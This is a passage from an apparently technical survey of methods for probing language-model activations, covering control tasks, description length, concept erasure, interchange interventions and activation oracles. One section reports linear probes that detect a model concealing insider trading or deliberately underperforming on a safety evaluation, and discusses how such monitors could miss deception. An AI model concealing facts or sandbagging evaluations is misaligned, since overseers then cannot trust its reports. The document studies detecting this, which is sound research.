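| 1–100 | 0 | 0.25 | 200.0 | 0.25 | 200.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.30 | 173.7 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.50 | 200.0 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.80 | 128.8 |
| Total | | | 292.2 | | 702.5 |

Without a probe, sending either set of tags would take 1,600 bits. The real tags follow a pattern that the probe finds after 100 examples, so most of the bits used to send them go to the first block. The probe has to learn the random tags word by word, and the sender keeps needing extra bits while it does. Once trained on all 800 examples, the probes might be equally accurate on new sentences, in which case accuracy would not distinguish the two tasks.

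Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word vectors before the model adds any context. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
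| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Word vectors at this layer contain no context, which the probe needs to identify an ambiguous word's real tag but not its random one. The code for the random tags was still 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly in eight of ten settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

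A second method, the variational code, adds the information in the probe's weights directly to the code length. It also removes units the probe can do without, so the experimenter doesn't have to pick the probe's size by hand. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

Code length and selectivity rank the two layers differently. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2. Code length alone measures the effort of learning the tags, so anything that makes them easier to learn shortens the code, including word identity that is easy to read from the layer. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length, by analogy with selectivity, gives a gap of 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, so layer 2 is better by this measure.

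In further experiments on a larger dataset, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For types of phrase, such as noun phrases, the online code grew from 570 to 1,081, close to the 1,149 needed with word vectors alone. The online and variational codes did not always rank the two networks the same way. In deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

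### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and complexity into one number. The proposal mentioned earlier to test a range of probes, which Belinkov attributes to Pimentel and others, plots accuracy against complexity instead. A probe is worth keeping if no other probe beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. If one layer's curve lies above another's at every level of complexity, the ranking does not depend on the choice of probe. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the probe's complexity, which must be stated with any claim about which layer is better.

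Control accuracy can measure a probe's complexity, since it rises with the probe's ability to memorise. Among the part-of-speech probes that Hewitt and Liang report in detail, the least complex has a control accuracy of 64.0 per cent and tags 97.0 per cent of words correctly. The most accurate tags 97.5 per cent correctly and has a control accuracy of 93.4 per cent. Its control accuracy is nearly 30 points higher for a gain of only half a point in tagging, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler probe.

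The trade-off is different for grammatical dependencies, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on, such as the verb for its subject. The control task arbitrarily assigns each word a rule that always attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 90.4 per cent accuracy with a control accuracy of 73.7. The best hidden-layer probe reached 94.7 per cent with a control accuracy of 93.5. The 4.3-point gain is too large to dismiss, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. The graph cannot show whether the hidden layers extracted that information from ELMo or computed it themselves.

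### What control accuracy measures

*Probing via Prompting* gives evidence that the probe is not the only thing that can learn a control task's random labels, so control accuracy is not necessarily a property of the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan gave GPT-2 the probing task as text instead of training a classifier on its activations. They trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, to make the model predict a symbol standing for the correct label, and kept GPT-2's own weights frozen.

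The prefix tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than a hidden-layer probe when GPT-2 was trained, but was barely better than guessing the most common tag when GPT-2's weights were random. This untrained baseline suggests that the prefix learned very little by itself, although it looked like the worst of the three methods on the control task. The table gives the percentages.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
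|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the network's weights were random, even though the methods and the random tags were the same. Control accuracy must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe. For example, a trained network may make individual words easier to recognise, and so make any list of words easier to memorise.

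The result rules out control accuracy as a fixed rating of a probe, but it is compatible with Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, in which they held the probe constant and attributed differences in control accuracy to the layers. They also compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on both skill and materials.

The evidence that the prefix learns little is weaker than it first appears. GPT-2 could not have known the random tags, so a prefix that predicted 74.5 per cent of them correctly must have learned a great deal from its training examples. The prefix may have failed on the random network only because it needs a working language model to operate through. Li, Cotterell and Sachan similarly suggest that noise in a random network hinders the prefix's learning, and they accept that the prefix could still learn the task on its own. A method's score on a random network therefore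 doesn't bound what the method can learn on a trained one.

Another response is to change the comparison. Pimentel and others proposed control functions, which transform the activation instead of the labels, for instance by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word. The measure is then the information that the transformation destroys:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the label, R the activation and c the control function. The comparison between BERT and fastText described earlier was of this kind. Belinkov reports later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, so this changes the interpretation more than the results.

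### Separating the words instead

Some researchers prevent memorisation by how they divide the data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why language models are bad at counting letters, as in "The number of p's in apple is". They trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They put each word in only one of the training, development and test sets, which they argue makes control tasks unnecessary.

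The argument holds as far as memorising whole words goes. If the split keeps test words out of the training set, a probe never sees their labels, so its accuracy on random labels would be near chance whatever its capacity. Selectivity would then be the ordinary accuracy minus a constant, and could not be used to distinguish a simple probe from a complex one.

A split by word leaves other shortcuts open. "Distribution" and "distributions" are different words with the same number of i's, so a probe trained on one might get the other right in testing. Long words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could do better than chance by estimating length. An untrained baseline, or test words matched for length, would help check for these shortcuts.

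Belinkov notes that the original control tasks suit properties of single words, because they test whether a probe memorises words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. If every sentence in a dataset appears only once, there is no repeated unit to which an experimenter could attach a random label.

### Controls for position

Probes of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, need a control for something other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks for this purpose in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from each token of a written chain and patched them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the patched run gave the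 correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks. Their main results cover 50 probes, one per task for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random activation that recovers the answer above a random one that fails to, so chance is 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. But activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating an activation's position in the chain.

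They trained two kinds of control probe to measure this:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can predict these labels only by working out the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the activations that earned them.

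| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes could decode position to some extent, but success rates by position explained little of their performance. Selectivity against the within-position control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes. The weakest result, from Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes, hardly counts as a success. That probe scored 0.524, and its within-position selectivity of 0.042 was smaller than the standard deviation of its scores across different parts of the data (0.053). Its selectivity against the origin control was negative.

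The answer to an easier question may also be recoverable from its activations more often throughout the chain. Shuffling labels between questions destroys this pattern as well as the one being studied, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would still look selective. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's activations together when splitting the data, which stops a probe from memorising particular questions but not from recognising what easy ones have in common. Shuffling labels among nearby positions within each question would test for this more directly.

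### Predicting the activations

All of these controls compare one probe's score with another's, but scores for different properties are hard to compare. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that linear probes on wav2vec2, a model of speech, identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, after adjusting for how common each label was. The two tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty, so the higher score doesn't show that the speaker's identity influences the activations more than the speech sound does.

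Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. It takes known features of the input, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the grammar of the sentence, and uses linear regression to predict the activation. The error measure is the share of the activations' variance that the regression fails to explain:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

A feature's contribution is measured by how much UV rises when the regression is fitted again without it. If two features carry the same information, removing one makes little difference because the other still supplies it. This addresses the confound behind the first control task. If grammatical category predicted activations only through its correlation with word identity, removing it would not raise UV while word identity stayed in the regression.

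In wav2vec2, removing the speaker's identity raised the error less than removing the speech sounds did, although the speaker had been easier to decode. After the model was further trained to recognise speakers, the regression explained almost none of the variance in the top layers without the speaker's identity, while removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers with some success, so information can be decodable even when it accounts for only a tiny part of what a layer represents.

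In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the grammatical features raised the error even when the regression still had fastText word vectors. Shen and colleagues conclude that word identity does not fully explain why grammar is decodable. However, their grammatical features also included word position and sentence length, so position may account for part of the effect. FastText vectors also only approximate word identity, so a grammatical label could improve the prediction by supplying details about the word that the vectors leave out.

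A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. Compressing the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the number used for acoustic features, reduced the measured contribution of words in wav2vec2 to about 57 per cent of its original value, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29 per cent. The researchers therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across models than in rankings of different features. The method is observational, so a feature that explains much of a layer's variance may have no effect on the model's output.

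## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

None of the controls above shows whether the source model uses what a probe decodes. Experimenters test this by changing the model's training data or its activations.

### Properties that training made useless

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. For tense, they kept only pairs from a standard dataset in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that every example had the same tense. They trained one model on 69,652 of these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then froze both models and trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences. No target word appeared in both the probes' training set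 and their test set. They did the same for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

The table gives the probes' accuracy on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Initial word vectors | Model trained on ordinary pairs | Model trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
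| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes scored 10 to 20 points lower when the word vectors started out random instead of pretrained, which means that much of what they decoded came from pretraining. Making the property useless for the task barely lowered their scores with either kind of vector.

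The filter probably left some present-tense sentences in the training data, because the parser that assigned the tenses matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with shorter activation vectors, which suggests that a network is more likely to keep irrelevant information when it has spare capacity.

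These experiments did not include transformers, and the evidence from other models is mixed. Belinkov cites one study in which models tended to base their predictions on the properties with the shortest description length, and another that found a mismatch between what probes decoded well and what mattered when the model was trained further on the same task.

### Removing a property from the activations

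A more direct test is to delete the property and let the model carry on. Iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and others published in 2020, does this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Call its weight matrix W.
2. Remove the part of each activation that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and remove the part that it reads.
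4. Repeat until a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The removal in step 2 multiplies the activation by a projection matrix P:

x′ = Px, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

P projects every activation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors that the classifier scores as zero. If W has a single row w, the formula becomes x′ = x − (w·x / w·w)w. For w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the fraction is 10/25, so x′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for x′ is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. One round rarely removes all the information about the label, because other directions usually correlate with the label too.

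In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on BERT. They removed a property, ran the rest of the network and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. Removing any directions can do damage, so they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the correct labels for the property and retrained the part of the network that followed, to see whether the predictions recovered.

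A probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor measure of how much removing that property impaired BERT's word predictions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but BERT predicted words about as well without them. Removing part-of-speech information impaired its predictions far more than removing random directions did.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Belrose and others published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a single formula. If the average activation is the same for every label, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. LEACE makes the averages equal. For a property with two labels, let d be the difference between the two average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Then

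x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

When x moves by d, the fraction rises by exactly 1, so the formula subtracts an extra d and the gap between the averages disappears. Of all the linear edits that remove this gap, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

Both methods remove only what a linear classifier can read. In the earlier example of two stored bits, the average activation is the same whether the bits match or differ. Neither method would remove anything, so the next feedforward block could still compare the bits and use the result. Copies of the information may also remain at other tokens, where a later attention block can retrieve them.

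Removal can also delete too much. Suppose sentences with plural subjects are usually longer in the dataset. The directions that predict grammatical number will then partly encode length, and deleting them could hurt the model's predictions because the model was using length. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, since random directions are unlikely to line up with anything the model uses. The problem grows with the number of labels, because a property with dozens of labels can take up hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions.

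Ravichander and colleagues therefore conclude that a model didn't need a property for a task if it performs just as well after the experimenter has suppressed that property. If its performance drops, they caution that the property may not be the reason. The first conclusion depends on complete suppression, which they did not fully achieve with a different method, training the network to prevent a probe from detecting the property.

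### Swapping one variable between two runs

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests how a model combines one piece of information with others, which deletion cannot show. It compares the model with a proposed algorithm. The experimenter swaps the value of one variable between two runs of the algorithm, makes the corresponding swap in the model and checks whether the model and the algorithm give the same answers.

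One hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, and adding it to the tens digits. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0. With that carry instead, the algorithm would answer 81 for 27 + 64. A model that works this way should also answer 81 when the experimenter replaces the part of its activation that holds the carry with the same part from 18 + 11.

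That part need not be a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, looks for it by training an alignment map, an invertible function φ that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. The experimenter decides in advance which of the new coordinates will stand for the variable. In the original method the map is a rotation R. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, the experimenter rotates both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates back:

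h* = Rᵀ[D R h_s + (I − D) R h_b].

Here h_b is the activation from the run under study (27 + 64), h_s is the activation from the other run (18 + 11), and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The model then continues from h*. Gradient descent adjusts only R to make the model's answers match the algorithm's. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out examples after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

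This is a stronger test than probing, because swapping the part has to change the model's output in a specified way. But the experimenter still trains the map to confirm the hypothesis, so a flexible enough map may succeed even if the model doesn't contain the hypothesized variable.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

With a single coordinate, the swap reduces to a patch along one direction. For a unit vector v,

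h* = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

The patch changes the output only if the two runs differ along v and the later layers respond to v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get these two properties from unrelated directions. The runs differ along the first direction, but it has no effect on the output. The second direction could affect the output, but activations along it normally stay constant. A patch along the sum of the two takes the difference along the first and adds part of it along the second.

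Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The table shows what happens to a run with input 1 when the other run has input 5.

| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Along the sum of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

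The last patch gives exactly the right output without touching the value that the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier work had found that the model tracks which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information, then patched in the value along that direction from prompts with the names in the opposite order. A successful patch gives "John" the higher logit. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits each patch removed, where more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

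| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction inside that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model answer correctly, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the gap. The block has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect the output. Most of the patch's effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. They trust the residual-stream direction, whose role they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism.

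In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations normally vary along some directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part. For h₃ in the copying network, they calculate that after the disconnected part is removed, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everybody accepts.

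That calculation follows Wu and colleagues in patching along the remaining part of h₃, which is shorter than a unit vector, without rescaling it. If it is rescaled to a unit vector, as in the formula above, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 under the rescaled test, so the test cannot distinguish it from h₃ here. This is because the network's output depends on only one direction, and both remainders point along it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction take the role of h₃. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the values inside a feedforward block with the residual stream.

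Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch inside the block flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of the prompts right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, they report accuracies of around 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit measure because several components often share one signal, so three components with effects this large would together reliably change the answer. Either way, a partial effect from one direction is poor evidence that the block stores the order of the names, and comparing it with the effect of patching the whole block is an easy way to notice the problem.

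### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Nothing in the general definition of an alignment requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
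- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input has its own activation, the map can use the activation to identify the input and look up whatever the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, the new coordinates combine parts from two inputs, a combination that no real input produces. The map can send this combination to any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such an activation exists by the third assumption. The map therefore supplies the algorithm, while the network only distinguishes inputs and produces outputs.

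The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could train one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some, using reversible neural networks as the maps. One task was to decide whether two equalities, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, are both true or both false. With rotations, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the last layer of a small trained network, which would normally suggest that the equalities are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still gave an accuracy above 80 per cent.

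They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task of naming the right person after "gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the same order in both sentences and picks a name accordingly. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The two smallest models had still not learned the task by the end of training, but the maps could align the algorithm with them too. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage from random weights onward. Rotations came close to that score only once training was complete.

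But an algorithm that first copies x₁ and then computes the answer stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map. More importantly, the maps for the naming task had low accuracy when the training and test sets had no names in common. They had learned facts about particular names, much as an oversized probe memorises words.

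Wu and colleagues wrote that an algorithm that scores 100 per cent is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the swaps the experimenter performed. But when the map is unrestricted, even untrained Pythia models can pass the test, so a perfect score can mean little. An untrained baseline is as useful here as it is for probes.

### Narrower maps and their limits

One reply is to allow only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that at the time nobody knew of a pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables need more than one linear dimension. If no model does, restricting the map to rotations loses little. But most searches had used linear maps, which could not have found a non-linear variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is some reason to think that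 the feature is linear, and they concede that they cannot formally justify their intuition that the rotations gave the truer picture of Pythia. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

Linear maps can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model that already handles grammar correctly. The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and nothing reads it. Suppose that a separate direction controls the verb, with a value of −1 for these singular subjects, and that any positive value would produce a plural verb such as "are". Call the two values g and n, and let the map use the coordinates

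z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g.

A sentence about a man has g = −1 and n = −1, so z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. For a woman, z₁ = 1. Swapping the woman's z₁ into the man's run gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, which translates back to g = 1 and n = z₂ + 2z₁ = 3, so the verb becomes plural. This makes it look as if the model chooses "is" or "are" by the subject's gender, but the model never does this, and the connection comes from the map. The 2 in the formula amplifies the change. With these numbers, a rotation could raise n only to 0, which is not quite enough to change the verb. The paper proves that rotations can also produce such false features, under stricter conditions.

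Each map in the experiments was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia 1B, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they located a "carry" in two-digit addition that rotations alone had failed to find. Researchers had taken the carry hypothesis seriously, unlike the link between gender and verbs.

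Sutter and colleagues then moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that each map had found and recorded the answers. In both cases, one direction separated the two kinds of input and a perpendicular direction changed the output. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. When they deleted the plane for the carry, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12 (with a standard deviation of 0.13). The drop is small but larger than would be expected from deleting random planes, so the plane may contribute something to addition, and backup components could have hidden part of its role. However, maps of the same kind could make the "carry" shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile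 with a real carry.

An absurd hypothesis makes a useful control. If a family of alignment maps can confirm that gender determines the number of a verb, its success with a sensible hypothesis is weak evidence. This control is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random labels, and researchers have also adapted control tasks to alignment maps. In early theoretical work, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes to a representation are guaranteed to preserve an alignment, but it starts from an alignment that is already correct, so it doesn't help distinguish a genuine alignment from a spurious one.

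### Probes as detectors

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses what a probe finds. For example, a company might want an alarm that goes off when its model is about to deceive a user. The probe can rely on a by-product that the model never uses, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies deception. Running the probe also takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. The experimenter does need to know whether the probe works on cases unlike those it was trained on.

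In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using simple material such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then applied the probes to more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC for telling deceptive responses from honest ones was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary conversations were wrongly flagged, the probe detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

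They still considered this performance not good enough for a robust defence. When deception is rare, most alarms can be false. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A deception probe might also respond to situations that invite deception, such as a question about a suspicious trade, rather than to deception itself. Testing it on honest answers to the same questions would reveal this, just as random labels reveal memorisation. Knowing whether the model uses the direction would still help to predict when the probe might fail. If the model does not use the direction, further training could remove it without making the model more honest, and the probe would then miss deception. A developer who relies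 on a probe therefore needs to retest it whenever the model changes.

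## Language models trained to describe activations in words

A probe like the deception detector answers one question, which the researcher has to choose before training it. Language models can respond to any question put to them in words, so researchers have trained some, called decoders here, to take a source model's activations as input and report what they contain. Decoders can learn far more than the probes described so far. But they also have their own knowledge of the world, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer came from the activations or from that knowledge.

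LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a decoder on examples that each contain an activation, a question and the correct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that each activation comes from a prompt written to give the source model a particular trait, such as talking like a pirate. The researcher therefore knows the right answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" An existing language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

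### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks. Each decoder, which they call an activation oracle, starts as a copy of the source model. To ask whether a film review is positive, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the source model on the review and save its activations at layer 18 for, say, three tokens.
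2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one question mark as a placeholder for each activation: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run and read the answer it writes.

The addition in step 3 first rescales the saved activation v to the length of the oracle's activation h:

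h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding either v = (0, 20) or v = (0, 2) gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of each activation but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because overwriting the placeholder, as LatentQA does, made the activations there grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are LatentQA questions about system prompts, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions on topics such as sentiment, tense or whether a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle must predict the words just before or just after the activations in the source text. In half of these it predicts the preceding words, so nearly a third of the training directly rewards the oracle for recovering the source model's input.

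### Secrets missing from the prompt

The best evidence for oracles comes from source models trained to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess one secret word without saying it. They asked each version for its word, which it did not reveal, and gave its activations to an oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so its weights contained no information about the secret words, and the word did not appear in the prompt.

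The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Always answering "moon", one of the 20 words, would score 5 per cent. On another test, the oracle reported a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. This result is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form.

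An oracle can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version further trained to give, for example, risky financial advice. Both models were given the same harmless request for a joke, so the subtraction should remove much of what the prompt contributed. An automated investigator using the oracle's descriptions could identify the general subject of the extra training about as well as one using an existing tool built for such comparisons.

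Many individual answers are still wrong, yet are worded with no sign of uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question several times and keeping an answer only if most attempts agree. In the paper's secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten attempts to agree raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that requirement. This check would not detect a decoder that consistently answers from its own knowledge rather than from the activations.

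### Answering from the recovered text

Suppose a source model processes a sentence about Japan, and a decoder reading its activation correctly answers "yen" when asked about the currency. The source model may have represented the currency, or the decoder may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activation and supplied "yen" from its own knowledge. The second possibility is the input-reconstruction confound, a practical version of the data processing argument about unlimited probes.

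Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested it with questions of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or from prompting it. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on LatentQA to read Llama's activations, and compared it with two setups in which an ordinary copy of Llama answered from text. In the text-only baseline, they gave the ordinary Llama the original text and the question. In the other, they replaced the original text with a reconstruction, made by a separate model they had trained to recover the text from the activations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

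| Question about | Decoder reading activations | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

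With another source model, Ministral 8B, the decoder averaged 0.61 and the text-only baseline 0.68. The scoring slightly favoured the decoder, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens and the untrained models tended to be wordy. These scores show that the decoder could have done just as well by reconstructing the text, though they do not prove that it did so. Earlier researchers had used results on these same questions as evidence that decoders work.

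*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reconstructing the input as readable text. One model writes this text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers using only the text. A researcher can then check the text against the real input, although the answering model can still add facts that aren't in the text.

### When the two models know different facts

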